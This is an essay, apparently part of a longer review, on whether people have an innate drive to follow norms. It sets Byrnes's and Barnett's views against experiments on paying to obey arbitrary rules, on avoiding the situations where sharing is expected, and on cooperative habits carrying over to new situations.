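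Barnett's second proposal faces this difficulty too. A neighbour who realises that sincere honesty would earn her your keys does not become sincerely honest by realising it. A convincing pretence would also get her the keys, and would leave her free to steal. Something other than the advantage has to produce the conviction. Natural selection might, if people with real convictions did better than pretenders, a possibility that evolutionary theorists have modelled. In that case, the readiness to form moral convictions would be innate after all. Upbringing might also produce the conviction, which brings us back to teaching.

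### From "special" to "innate"

Byrnes's everyday examples show that people treat norms differently from useful habits, but they don't show why. People may have learned to do this, just as drivers learn to react differently to a red light than to a red balloon. Adults teach children about theft in moral terms and punish thieves, but they don't moralize about bookmarks or punish people who use them. Either the moral teaching or the punishment might produce the contrast without any innate drive.

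*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that from early in human history, approval and disapproval worked as reinforcement and punishment, and that these sanctions started the transmission of norms. A child whose family frowns whenever she grabs food will grab it less, and later she may frown at others. However, the paper uses "norm" to mean only a regularity in behaviour. Byrnes wants to explain why people are proud of keeping a rule or ashamed of breaking it in private, and a theory of how behaviour spreads doesn't automatically explain that.

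Heyes's *Rethinking Norm Psychology* supports the case for teaching. If she is right that people get their specialised ways of thinking about rules from culture rather than genes, children might learn from the adults around them both which rules to follow and how to treat something as a rule.

Byrnes replies to both that teaching and sanctions work only on someone disposed to respond to them. A frown, for example, won't deter a child who doesn't mind it. He develops the point in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, where he compares a parent's praise with the pleasure a defiant child gets from her own defiant thoughts. The pleasure comes at exactly the right moment, perhaps 3,000 times a day. The praise comes a few times a day, sometimes when she has misbehaved without getting caught. She may also not enjoy the praise, or may even dislike it.

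He also relies on studies of heredity, which he reads as showing that parenting style can affect how children behave but that the effects fade when they grow up. This is weaker support for his argument. Such studies explain differences between people, so they can't be used to explain much about the origin of something nearly everyone in a society has learned, such as that theft is wrong.

The point about praise is better, but it proves less than Byrnes needs. Teaching has to appeal to something the learner already wants, but that could be one of several things. *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012) proposes innate machinery for norms as a "tentative hypothesis". Byrnes proposes a wish to be liked and admired. A simpler possibility is that babies come to value smiles because smiles come with milk and warmth, much as adults value banknotes for what they buy. On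 that view, only hunger, a need for warmth and a general ability to learn would be innate.

A possible answer comes from *Against empathy-by-default*, where Byrnes argues that a good feeling carried over from one situation to another fades once experience shows that the second brings no reward. By the same reasoning, a person who valued approval only for its benefits should stop valuing it from people who can do nothing for her. Yet many people care what a dead grandmother would have thought of them. This suggests that they value approval for other reasons too, though someone who thinks we learn to value approval could reply that it brings benefits so often that few people have occasion to unlearn this.

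Comparing people who received the same teaching might be more informative than comparing theft with shoes. Byrnes writes in *Response to nostalgebraist* that when people tried to persuade sociopaths to be kind because it is right, the sociopaths mostly became better at manipulating others, and that appealing to their interest in staying out of prison worked better. If some people understand a moral lesson and remain unmoved by it, the rest of us must have something they lack. But Byrnes is recalling the failed attempts at persuasion from a popular book, and says he isn't certain of the source. The difference might instead come from childhood. A commenter under *Against empathy-by-default* suggested that many psychopaths learned their behaviour in abusive homes, where being nice brought no benefit.

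Even firm evidence of an innate capacity for norms would not show that a special motive drives it. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* finds a powerful case that human minds have a system dedicated to norms, but no convincing case so far that the system has its own motive, though it leaves the possibility open. This is less of a problem for Byrnes than for someone who believes in a pure desire to follow rules, because he traces norm-following to a wish that has many other effects. He would still need direct evidence that this wish is innate and that it is what makes people follow norms.

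### Individual motives and cultural change

Late in the exchange, Byrnes asked Barnett what he called an honest question. Suppose Byrnes's friends and other people he respects all believe genocide is very bad. He unconsciously wants to fit in with them, so he comes to believe it too, and writes to politicians urging military intervention in Myanmar. Is he being selfish, because he benefits from fitting in, or altruistic, because the suffering of distant strangers now moves him?

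Barnett answered that such concern is usually sincere, and that his theory was about how much people care. People give far more weight to themselves and those close to them than to distant strangers.

Byrnes thought this understated how strongly people follow prevailing norms. Writing a letter takes little effort, but on his view it may also be all that the letter-writer's friends expect of him. If the people he admired gave away half their income to help refugees, then on Byrnes's theory we would expect him to give far more than he does now and to feel that this was simply the right thing to do.

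Byrnes nevertheless called Barnett's main conclusion partly right. He thought Barnett had failed to separate the decisions of individuals from the evolution of cultures. Individuals care intensely about doing what would look good to the people they respect. In Byrnes's view, this drive doesn't limit which behaviors a person can come to approve of, so he thinks he would probably approve of genocide, or of hopping backwards, if the people he respects approved of them.

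At the level of culture, the content of norms is less arbitrary, because people's other drives favour some norms over others. A fashion for hopping backwards would be hard to sustain because it would make people's ankles sore. But signalling can sustain norms that go against these drives. If members of a religion fast to show their devotion, anyone who stops may look less devout, so all of them may keep fasting even if each would rather eat. Byrnes thinks one could partly predict which norms will spread in a society from features such as its technology, how alike its members are and how much they move around.

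The distinction allows both men to be right, because self-interest can explain why a norm spread without explaining why a particular person keeps it. Imagine a port where merchants who cheat lose their customers. Honest firms prosper, newcomers copy them, and within a generation the townspeople despise cheating. Barnett can explain why the port has this norm and why it might decay if trade moved elsewhere. But an apprentice there may be honest because the master he admires is honest, and he may never have worked out whether honesty is profitable.

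The two levels are less separate than this makes them sound. A culture can shift away from a painful norm only if individuals resist it, evade it or argue against it. Hunger and compassion must therefore affect how readily each person adopts a norm, as well as which norms last. Someone who feels sick at the sight of blood will be reluctant to adopt his friends' enthusiasm for killing. Norms could be "totally arbitrary", as Byrnes calls them, only if the wish for admiration acted alone, which it never does in real people.

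Byrnes's account can also fit almost any norm, because he can attribute comfortable norms to people's other drives and uncomfortable ones to signalling. A better test would be whom people learn their norms from. Byrnes remarks that adolescents tend to disrespect their parents but respect slightly older friends. If admiration drives learning, a fourteen-year-old should take her norms from the seventeen-year-olds she looks up to, even if her parents control her pocket money and do most of the punishing. If sanctions drive it instead, she should side with whoever can reward or hurt her most. The test would be difficult in practice because older friends can also impose sanctions, such as no longer inviting her.

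## Keeping a rule that brings no benefit

Experimenters test whether people keep rules without reward or punishment by giving them a rule that costs money to keep, leaving them alone and counting how many keep it.

These experiments need a testable definition of internalisation. Here, a person has internalised a norm if she keeps it even though it leaves her worse off and she expects no reward, sanction or audience. Someone who waits for the green light on an empty road at three in the morning, with no camera, seems to qualify because she stands in the cold for a minute and gains nothing.

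The wait has to be inconvenient, because a person with nowhere to be might wait out of idleness. The consequences she expects matter more than the actual ones, since a woman who wrongly suspects a hidden camera may be waiting to avoid a fine. Even when experimenters remove any real audience, they can't stop participants from imagining one.

Whether a person keeps a rule does not prove whether she has internalised it. She may keep it because she misunderstood the instructions or wants to spare somebody harm. Experiments are therefore more informative when they use a rule that people can break without hurting anyone, and check that participants understand what they will lose by obeying it.

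### Accepting a norm and being in its grip

People can sincerely endorse a norm without feeling bound by it, or feel bound by one they reject. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), the philosopher Allan Gibbard distinguished accepting a norm from being in its grip. He tied acceptance to what a person would avow in open discussion with others. He illustrated the distinction with Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. Many protested but carried on. Gibbard thought they accepted that they ought to stop, but were in the grip of norms about cooperating with the person in charge.

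Milgram's volunteers had an audience in the experimenter, who was urging them on. Someone can therefore feel compelled to follow a norm without having internalised it in the experimental sense.

Daniel Kelly, a philosopher who worked on the study of the whipped sailor, makes a related distinction in his essay for Emotion Researcher. An avowed norm is a rule that someone deliberately imposes on himself, such as writing in a journal for half an hour every day. People usually act on internalised norms without deliberating. They follow incentivised norms from an instrumental motive, as when a driver who loves speed keeps to 55 miles an hour wherever she might meet the police.

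An experiment that removes the police will show that the driver obeys only because of enforcement, but it can't distinguish the journal-keeper's habit from an internalised norm, because he already gives up half an hour every evening with nobody watching. Effort may be a better clue, since he has to make himself write, while a person who has internalised a norm often finds it hard to break. Kelly expects people to need inhibition to break such norms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research suggesting that breaking a promise takes self-control, though it describes the details as unclear.

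### Whether the motive is a basic one

Kelly gives four possible explanations for what motivates people if they do keep norms for their own sake, and doesn't choose between them. In the first, the motivation comes from a basic emotion such as anger, disgust or shame. A man who has learned that queue-jumping is wrong gets angry at it much as he would at an insult, and the anger makes him object.

In the second answer, there can be other ingredients, including desires and the urge to imitate that young children show very early, and the motive for keeping a norm can differ from the motive for punishing people who break it. In the third, shame and anger are themselves made up of simpler pleasant and unpleasant feelings. In the fourth, the mind's system for norms has a motive of its own that can't be broken down into other emotions or desires.

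Kelly suggests two ways to support the fourth answer. Researchers could look for a similar motive in other animals, as others have done for curiosity, although most currently think that the full range of norm-related behaviour is uniquely human. They could also rule out the alternative sources one at a time. Byrnes's proposal fits the second answer best, with the wish for approval as the ingredient. Counting the people who obey a rule cannot show which answer is right, because the count would not distinguish people who wait at a red light out of shame from those who wait from a bare sense of duty.

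### Putting a price on obedience

Economists can leave the source of the motive open and still measure its strength. In the simplest model, a person chooses the option that gives her the highest total of

U = m + w × n

Here m is the money she takes home, n is 1 if she keeps the norm and 0 if she breaks it, and w is the weight she gives to keeping it, measured in money.

Suppose Ana and Ben each receive €4 if they keep a rule and €6 if they break it. Ana puts a weight of 3 on keeping the rule, so keeping it is worth 4 + 3 = 7 to her, and she keeps it. Ben's weight is 0.5, so keeping it is worth only 4.5 to him, and he breaks it. He may understand the rule as well as Ana does and may even defend it in conversation. If breaking the rule paid €8, Ana would break it too, although her weight would still be 3.

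Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, use a version that allows people to comply in part:

U = m − φ × g(d)

The distance d is how far someone's action departs from the norm. The function g turns that distance into a loss of utility, which rises faster and faster as the distance grows, and φ is the person's sensitivity to norms. If the norm is to share a sum equally, someone with a very high φ gives half, someone with a φ near zero gives nothing, and people in between give some, but less than half.

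In this model, sensitivity to norms is a trait of the person, while the norm itself depends on the situation. The model therefore predicts that people who pay to keep a pointless rule in one task will also be more willing to follow whatever norm applies in the next. But the sensitivity number doesn't distinguish between motives, since shame, pride, respect for rules and a vague worry that the experimenter will mind would all raise it.

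### Red lights on a screen

To measure this sensitivity, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov had students at Maastricht University walk a stick figure across a computer screen, past five red traffic lights. Each light turned green five seconds after the figure reached it, but the student could press a button and walk on at any time. Everyone started with €8 and lost eight cents a second. A student who never waited finished with about €6, and one who waited at every light with about €4. The instructions included the sentence "The rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green." They gave no reason for the rule and mentioned no penalty for breaking it. If students asked about the consequences of walking through a red light, the experimenter replied that the instructions contained everything relevant.

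Of the students who read this rule, 62.5 per cent waited at all five lights. They might have waited because real traffic lights had trained them to stop. To test this, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov replaced the rule with a statement that each light would change after five seconds for 48 of the 600 participants. Only 12.5 per cent of these students waited at every light. The lights alone had some effect, but most of the obedience depended on the stated rule.

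The students then played games with one another. In one, groups of four played ten rounds in which each person could keep tokens or contribute them to a common pot. Each token in the pot returned half a token to every member, so the group did best if everyone contributed everything, but each person earned most by contributing nothing. Without telling the students, the experimenters had grouped together those who waited longest at the lights. Both kinds of group began by contributing 58 per cent of their tokens on average. By the tenth round, the groups that had waited longest were contributing 64 per cent and the others 29 per cent.

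In unsorted groups, students who waited longer at red lights did not pay in more, so Kimbrough and Vostroknutov argue that generosity does not explain this result. They suggest that rule-followers keep to a norm of contributing as long as others do, and that a few selfish members are enough to make that norm break down. The evidence for this last claim is only marginally significant. Still, the results from the sorted groups make it likely that the first task measured more than a reaction to traffic lights.

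It is less clear that the students felt unobserved. They were in a laboratory and knew that more stages would follow, so some may have waited to make a good impression, as Kimbrough and Vostroknutov acknowledge. They also accept that the waiting could be called an "experimenter demand" effect, in which participants do what they think the researcher wants. They reply that people would have no reason to care what the researcher wants unless they were sensitive to norms. This is a fair defence of their measure, but it does not show that the motive works without an audience, because the researcher may have been the audience.

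### Respect for the rule, or for other people's expectations

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tried to separate the motives that a single weight combines. Their model attributes conformity to intrinsic respect for rules, incentives, social expectations and concern for others. They tested it on 14,034 anonymous participants, mostly American workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk.

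Participants moved a circle past one red light to a finishing line. They began with 20 units, worth a dollar in total, and lost one unit every second. Waiting for green, as the rule required, cost them about half of what they could have earned, and breaking the rule harmed nobody. Of the 4,970 people who went straight to the task, 70 per cent still waited. Another 2,762 people first had to answer questions about how much they would earn by obeying and by disobeying, and 58 per cent of them waited. Some of the obedience in the first group was therefore probably due to inattention, but most people in the second group obeyed even though they had just worked out how much money they would lose.

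In a version without traffic lights, the rule was to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared, and about 60 per cent of 1,251 people still obeyed. In *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018) removed the waiting as well. They told participants that the rule was to put balls into a blue bucket, although a yellow one paid more. Participants in five countries made similar choices. According to Gächter and colleagues, an average of 56 per cent followed the rule.

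Although participants did the task alone, people still had expectations about what others would do and approve of. Gächter and colleagues described the traffic-light task to 99 outsiders, and 90 per cent thought most people would find it socially inappropriate to break the rule. Another 95 outsiders guessed what share of participants had obeyed, and their median guess was 60 per cent, close to the truth. A pointless rule had produced both of the expectations that Bicchieri regards as necessary for a social norm.

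To test how much these expectations matter, the researchers asked new participants what they would do in five situations, ranging from one in which at most 20 per cent of others disapproved of breaking the rule to one in which more than 80 per cent did. Their choices affected their pay. The share who obeyed rose with the level of disapproval, from 35 per cent to 56 per cent. When the situations differed instead in how many other people obeyed, the share rose with that number from 29 per cent to 56 per cent. Many people evidently follow a rule partly because others follow it or disapprove of breaking it.

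About one in five participants obeyed the rule in all five situations, and about three in ten never did. Combining these results with a later repetition, Gächter and colleagues estimate that 23 per cent of people follow the rule unconditionally, and they treat this as a lower bound on respect for rules. It is the best available estimate of how common a motive is that does not depend on what other participants do or think. But the experimenter stated the same rule in all five situations, so someone who obeyed to please the experimenter would also have looked unconditional. And even in the situation with the least disapproval, a few people might still have disapproved.

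In other experiments in the series, participants who watched six earlier players run the light obeyed 55 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for people who repeated the task alone. In groups of two or more, a single rule-breaker lowered obedience by around eight percentage points, while seeing everyone obey hardly raised it. In *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) also found that violations lead to further violations, using a new task with strong incentives to break the rule.

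A further experiment added reasons to obey one at a time, with about 500 people in each version. When people were alone and had nothing else at stake, 55 per cent obeyed. When breaking the rule cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, 61 per cent obeyed. A 10 per cent chance of losing all their earnings for breaking the rule barely changed the result, but a 90 per cent chance raised obedience to 78 per cent. Concern for others and fear of punishment both increased obedience, though most of it occurred without them.

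Byrnes's argument, however, is about norms that people absorb over years from those they admire. Participants in the experiment had first read the red-light rule only a minute or two earlier, so they hadn't internalised it. Something more general must have led them to follow it, perhaps a norm of obeying whoever is running things. The experiment shows that some people will pay to follow an arbitrary rule, which fits Byrnes's view that a norm's content can be arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they would be proud of having waited or ashamed of having gone.

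People who scored higher on a questionnaire about proneness to shame were more likely to obey, which points towards feelings of that kind. Shame usually involves thinking about how one looks to others, so some participants who were alone may have been imagining a witness. How an imagined audience could influence someone is a question for Byrnes's theory of the brain. More patient people were also more likely to obey, as one would expect in a task about waiting. Keeping this rule takes self-control too, so it is hard to use effort here to tell internalised rules from avowed ones.

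### Avoiding the request and avoiding the facts

Other experiments let people avoid a situation in which a norm would apply, and many do. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) asked 40 students at Carnegie Mellon University to divide $10 in the dictator game, in which an anonymous receiver has to accept whatever split the other person chooses. The students offered $2.40 on average, although the receiver could not retaliate.

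Before the receivers heard anything about the game, the experimenters made the students a second offer. A student could take $9 and leave, and the receiver would get nothing and never learn there had been money to share. Eleven of the 40 students accepted, although the offer should not have appealed to anyone who cared only about how the money was divided. By staying in the game, a selfish student could have kept all $10, and a generous one could have kept $9 and given the receiver the remaining dollar.

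Two of those 11 had already decided to keep the whole $10, so they gave up a dollar to keep a stranger from finding out. The other nine had planned to give something. In their defence, one could say that they had internalised a norm of sharing and were glad to escape a situation where it applied. In the model, a person who would otherwise feel obliged to hand over $5 is better off leaving with $9 and a clear conscience.

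A second study weakens this defence. Some students played a private version in which receivers got any gift as part of their payment for another task and never knew that someone had chosen to give it. If the students had wanted to escape their own sense of obligation, they should have wanted to leave this version too, but only one did. Dana and colleagues conclude that much giving comes from a wish not to fall short of others' expectations, rather than from concern for their welfare.

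Students who left hid their choice from the receiver but not from the experimenter, who handed them the $9. They apparently cared more about the stranger's opinion than about the researcher's. This slightly weakens the suspicion that people in the traffic-light task obeyed mainly for the researcher's sake, though the two tasks involve different norms. It also shows that people can pay to protect their image even when their reputation is not at stake, because the stranger would never have known who they were. Dana and colleagues suggest that caring about appearances is useful so often that people can't stop doing it when it isn't.

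The results are compatible with some people having an internalised norm of sharing. Nearly three-quarters of the students stayed in the game, and those who stayed gave almost as much on average as the whole group had planned to give. But the receivers in that game learned what had happened, so the students who stayed may also have been giving for the sake of appearances.

Outside the laboratory, people also avoid being asked for help. Dana and colleagues describe a 1973 study in which a caller whose voice suggested he was Black rang white Americans, apparently by mistake. He said he had used his last coin and needed someone to phone a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

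People can also avoid learning how their choices affect others. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber gave participants a choice between two divisions of money. When participants knew what each option would pay, only 26 per cent chose the selfish one, according to *Strategic Ignorance in the Presence of Bystanders* (2022). In other versions, participants could leave themselves or the recipient uncertain about how their choice affected the outcome, and they were significantly less generous. Several later studies have confirmed that many people prefer not to know whether what benefits them harms someone else.

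People may have been protecting their reputation when they kept the other person uninformed, but that explanation works less well when they avoided learning how their own choice would affect that person. A thoroughly selfish person would not bother to find out, but she would also have chosen selfishly if she had known. The drop in generosity must therefore come from people who would have been fair if they had known. They seem to hold a norm against knowingly hurting someone for a small gain, but feel no duty to find out whether they are doing so. If they were avoiding guilt, the norm influenced them even in private, though they could escape its influence by staying uninformed.

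## Whether norms are useful habits carried over to new situations

In the traffic-light experiments, most people gave up money to follow a rule they had only just read. Perhaps they did so because following rules usually benefits them. Someone who follows instructions at work, at the airport and at the doctor's generally fares better than someone who doesn't. After thirty years of this, she may wait at a pointless red light on a screen without asking what she gains by it. On this view, she waits out of a useful habit rather than any special attachment to norms, and the experiment is one of the few situations where that habit costs her money.

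Barnett argued informally for a similar idea. Byrnes rejects the idea that people over-generalise in this way, because he thinks they soon notice when a lesson no longer applies. Psychologists and economists have developed the idea in more detail, mostly by studying cooperation, which here means making oneself worse off to benefit someone else.

### The social heuristics hypothesis

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually gives a good enough answer without much thought. According to the social heuristics hypothesis, which the psychologist David Rand and colleagues set out in 2014, people learn such rules for dealing with one another.

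Suppose a woman runs a corner shop. Her customers come back every week and talk to each other, so cheating one of them would cost her far more than she gained. She gives the right change so often that she stops thinking about it. One summer she looks after a stall at a fair in a distant town, where she will never see the customers again, and she still gives the right change out of habit. If she thought about it, she might realise she could safely cheat here, and the hypothesis implies that some people in her position would then do so.

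Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand explain in *From good institutions to good norms* why such an inflexible default could be worth having. Thinking through every encounter takes effort, and people are often tired, distracted or in a hurry. A rule of thumb that is right most of the time can serve them better than working out each case, even if it occasionally leads them to give money away.

If the hypothesis is right, people who live where cooperation benefits them should be kinder to strangers, even when nothing enforces kindness. They should also cooperate more when they decide quickly than when they think it over. Researchers have tested both predictions and found more support for the first.

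### Training people to cooperate

Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, tried to create a cooperative habit in less than 20 minutes. Participants at a Harvard laboratory played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earned 4 units if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 or 6 units, depending on the training environment, and the cooperator earned nothing. Thirty units were worth a dollar.

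In the cooperative environment, the same two people had a seven-in-eight chance of playing another round together. A player who defected against a cooperative partner immediately gained one extra unit. But if the partner then refused to cooperate again, the defector would earn 1 unit instead of 4 in every later round, losing about 21 units over the seven more rounds she could expect on average. In the other environment, the chance of another round was only one in eight, and defecting brought two extra units, with an expected later loss of less than half a unit. Participants mostly learned to cooperate in the first environment and to defect in the second.

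They then made a series of one-off, anonymous decisions. In the dictator game, people from the cooperative environment gave away 22.7 per cent of their money, compared with 9.5 per cent for the others. In a trust game, one player could send money to another, and the amount tripled on the way. Recipients from the cooperative environment returned 33.7 per cent of it, compared with 22.1 per cent for the others. The cooperative group was more generous despite finishing its training slightly poorer, as Peysakhovich and Rand had given the other group more money at the start.

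Participants might have learned what other people are like rather than how to behave. Those trained to cooperate expected more back in the trust game, 48 units compared with 33, and they might have given more in the dictator game because they thought the receiver was generous. To test this, Peysakhovich and Rand ran an online version with 237 Americans in which the receivers had not played the earlier game. People trained to cooperate still gave more, 27.4 per cent compared with 16.5 per cent.

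The experiment is good evidence that the incentives in one situation can affect what people do in another. It was small, though, with 96 participants in the main test. It also had no untrained group for comparison, so cooperative training may have made people kinder, or the other training may have made them meaner.

The effect may also be brief. Peysakhovich and Rand describe two experiments by other economists, in which people got used to a game that rewarded cooperation before the rules changed so that it no longer did. People cooperated a little at first, then almost stopped, as Byrnes would expect. Peysakhovich and Rand reply that surroundings outside the laboratory rarely change so abruptly. The shopkeeper's honesty is reinforced every working day, which could keep the habit strong enough for her occasional trip to a fair.

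To look for the effect of such daily lessons, Stagnaro and colleagues asked 707 Americans how much confidence they had in the police and the courts. Those with more confidence gave slightly more in a dictator game, and the result was the same in a repeat of the study with 1,705 people. The correlation was weak, at about 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match. The influence may also run the other way, if generous people tend to think better of the police.

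Incentives can even weaken a good habit. Stagnaro and colleagues cite a study of Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Parents had been punctual out of consideration for the staff, but after the fine was introduced they apparently saw lateness as something they could pay for, and more of them came late.

### Deciding in a hurry

If cooperation is an automatic default, people should cooperate more when they have no time to think. In 2012 Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published ten studies that seemed to confirm this. In the basic design, as Horowitz and Michalaki describe it in *Social Heuristics Hypothesis*, participants played a common-pot game like Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's, in which each person earned most by putting in nothing. Participants who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than those who had to wait at least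 that long.

Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined results from 21 research teams that repeated one of these studies using a method they had committed to in advance. With all participants included, those who were hurried contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait. In the original study, by the same calculation, hurried participants contributed 8.6 points more.

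But about two-thirds of the hurried participants in the replication missed the ten-second limit. When Bouwmeester and colleagues excluded them, as the original study had done, the hurried group contributed 10.37 points more, compared with 15.31 in the original.

Leaving people out in this way can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose that generous people make up their minds faster, and that the time limit changes nobody's choice. If the researchers remove the slow people from the hurried group, they are left mainly with generous ones. If they also remove the fast people from the waiting group, they lose generous ones there. The hurried group will then look more generous than the waiting group. Bouwmeester and colleagues considered their results consistent with this explanation.

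Rand (2017), in *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, called the results ambiguous. When most of a group ignores the time limit, averaging over the whole group hides much of any real effect. He calculated that the data allowed for an effect as large as 5.45 points. He also controlled for many differences between participants, such as how trusting they were, and the gap among those who had kept to the time limits did not shrink. This is some evidence for a real effect, but he devised the analyses after seeing the results, and participants may differ in ways that nobody measured.

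In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, Rand (2016) combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants and found that intuition favoured cooperation. With newer experiments added, the effect is much smaller, and most of it comes from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Without those six, intuition raises cooperation by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. *Altruism, fast and slow?* combines 22 experiments on giving, with over 12,000 people, and reports an overall effect of intuition very close to zero.

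Capraro (2023), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, reviewed a wider range of behaviour, including truth-telling and returning favours. He concluded that intuition favours self-preservation, so people who go by intuition avoid harm to themselves, and avoid harming others especially when doing so could put themselves at risk. This is still a theory of internalised rules of thumb, but the rules serve more to protect the person following them than to benefit others.

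These results weaken the claim about speed more than the claim that habits carry over. The shopkeeper could be honest at the fair out of habit and still be honest after thinking for an hour. *Habits of Virtue* provides some evidence that reflection matters, because training had a clear effect only on people who got at least one of three trick questions wrong. (In one question, Mark and Adam's ages add up to 28, Mark is 20 years older, and the task is to find Adam's age. Many people answer 8, but he is 4.) However, only 31 people got all three right, and people who are good at such puzzles may differ from the rest in other ways.

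### How a habit would survive without reward

Reinforcement learning offers a more exact way to compare these theories. Suppose a cashier gives a customer £10 too much in change, and the customer hands it back. The customer may have predicted that the cashier would notice. She may have learned from past experience to value returning money, without working out the consequences this time. She may find honesty rewarding in itself, or the thought of her friends' disapproval unpleasant. She may not have considered keeping the money at all. A norm could influence her in any of these ways. The habit account explains her behaviour by the value she has learned from experience, whereas Byrnes's drive affects what she finds rewarding in the first place.

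In a simple model of learning, each new experience adjusts the learned value of an action:

new value = old value + a × (reward − old value)

The number a, between 0 and 1, determines how fast she learns. Suppose honesty has a value of 10 for her and a is 0.2. If honesty stops bringing rewards, its value falls to 8 after one occasion, 6.4 after two and about 1 after ten. But if honesty brings a reward of 10 on nine occasions out of ten and nothing on the other, its value will stay around 9. A habit can therefore survive many unrewarded occasions as long as rewarded ones keep coming.

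The calculation assumes she treats all these occasions alike. If she can tell which ones will bring no reward, she will learn a separate value for them, and that value will fall towards zero. Rand and Byrnes disagree largely about how finely people draw such distinctions. Rand's hypothesis requires that people fairly often overlook the difference between a friend who will return a favour and a stranger who won't.

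In another version of the habit view, the reward is approval rather than money or safety. Babies may learn to value approval because it comes with food and warmth. Once approval has become rewarding in itself, a child can learn through it things that she could not safely or easily learn from experience. A scolding can teach her to avoid poisonous mushrooms before she eats one. A farmer's son who plants corn badly would have to wait months for the poor harvest, and might then blame the weather, but his father can frown at him straight away.

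People can also learn useless practices from approval. The Kantu' of Kalimantan, in Indonesian Borneo, choose where to plant by watching birds for omens. When a field does badly, its owner can conclude that he made a mistake in the ritual, so failures do little to discredit the practice. His neighbours think him sensible for consulting the birds and would disapprove if he tried something else. The practice may be useful because it effectively picks fields at random, which keeps farmers from all crowding onto land that did well last year. But approval could keep it going even without that benefit.

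### Where the predictions differ

The table compares a habit account based on payoffs, such as the social heuristics hypothesis, with an account based on a norm drive, like Byrnes's.

| Situation | Carried-over habit | Norm drive |
|---|---|---|
| The rule stops paying | People drop it as they learn the new payoffs | People keep it while those they admire still approve of it |
| Someone enters a new setting | She keeps the rule if the setting resembles the old one | She keeps the rule if she thinks people she admires would expect it there |
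| A stranger breaks the rule at no cost to her | She doesn't mind, unless criticising people has also paid | She disapproves |
| She keeps the rule in private | She feels little | She feels proud, or ashamed if she lapses |
| The rule has never been useful | She doesn't learn it | She learns it if people she admires follow it |

Payoffs and opinions usually change together, so everyday life seldom shows which of them sustains a practice. A company could test this by ending its bonus for reporting one's own mistakes while its most respected engineers kept reporting theirs. If junior staff stopped within weeks, the bonus had probably been sustaining the practice. If they continued for years, this would be hard to explain as a useful habit, unless reporting mistakes still helped them in some other way.

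Peysakhovich and Rand ran a second experiment that bears on condemnation. After the same kind of training, 122 participants could pay to reduce the earnings of people who had been selfish towards somebody else. Those from the cooperative environment spent more on punishing complete selfishness and aimed their punishments more precisely at selfish people. But when the experimenters asked how socially inappropriate the selfish choices were, the difference between the groups' answers was not statistically significant.

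Peysakhovich and Rand take the extra punishment as a sign that participants had internalised a norm and not just got used to cooperating. Earlier research had found that people who cooperate more do not reliably punish more, so a habit of cooperating shouldn't turn into a habit of punishing. This makes their best-known evidence for carry-over hard to explain by habit alone. If they are right, 20 minutes of useful cooperation was enough to make people willing to enforce a rule.

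Stagnaro and colleagues then found the opposite. They had 516 people play a repeated game, in some cases with a central authority that punished those who contributed too little. People who had played under the authority gave more in a later dictator game but were not significantly more willing to punish selfishness, except to the extent that those who gave more also punished more. Stagnaro and colleagues had reasoned that people who learn only a rule of thumb should repeat the rewarded behaviour, which was giving, while people who learn a norm should also punish those who break it. The result therefore favours the habit account of this kind of carry-over, but it doesn't explain why people condemn those who break norms.

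The difference may have arisen because people in the prisoner's dilemma had to do their own punishing. A player whose partner defected could defect in return, which was often worthwhile when partners stayed together for many rounds. In the later study, the authority did the punishing, so participants had no practice at it. A supporter of the habit account could therefore say that people in both experiments carried over exactly what they had practised.

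Peysakhovich and Rand suggest that people internalise behaviour that is typically successful, but wearing comfortable shoes is typically successful too, and it is not a norm. Their experiments cannot show why only some successful behaviour becomes a norm, because all the behaviour they trained affected other people. A useful comparison would be to teach people a method for solving puzzles alone and reward them for it until they used it automatically. Researchers could then test whether those people would pay to punish strangers who used a worse method, which presumably hardly anyone would do.

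### Explaining condemnation and useless rules

The habit account is most convincing as an explanation of why people follow a norm even on the occasional day when they don't benefit from it. It requires no new motive, and the calculation above shows how a habit could survive. Condemnation is harder for the account to explain, because a person who objects to a queue-jumper in another queue gains nothing and may start an argument.

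Defenders of the habit account can reply that condemnation is often useful too. Stagnaro and colleagues cite evidence that people use punishment to signal that they are cooperative. A woman who criticises a dishonest colleague may find that others trust her more, and if this happens often enough, she may start to criticise dishonesty even when there is nobody to impress. Like Barnett's suggestion about trust, this would explain why people don't condemn others for wearing tight shoes.

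This is a good reply, but it assumes that other people already care whether someone condemns dishonesty. They may have a practical reason to care, since they want to know whom they can trust with money. That kind of reason is much weaker for a rule about hats, because a man who keeps his hat on in church is no more likely to steal. The congregation might infer that he doesn't care about rules in general, but only if they already treat taking hats off in church as a rule.

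A defender of the view that norms are carried-over habits can explain obedience to useless rules by appealing to a broader habit. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's participants had never gained anything by walking a stick figure slowly across a screen, but they had often gained by following instructions. This habit has to be very broad, however. Someone who has learned to follow whatever rules the people around her follow, useful or not, already has much of the general readiness to adopt norms that Byrnes wants to explain, so the remaining disagreement is about where that readiness came from.

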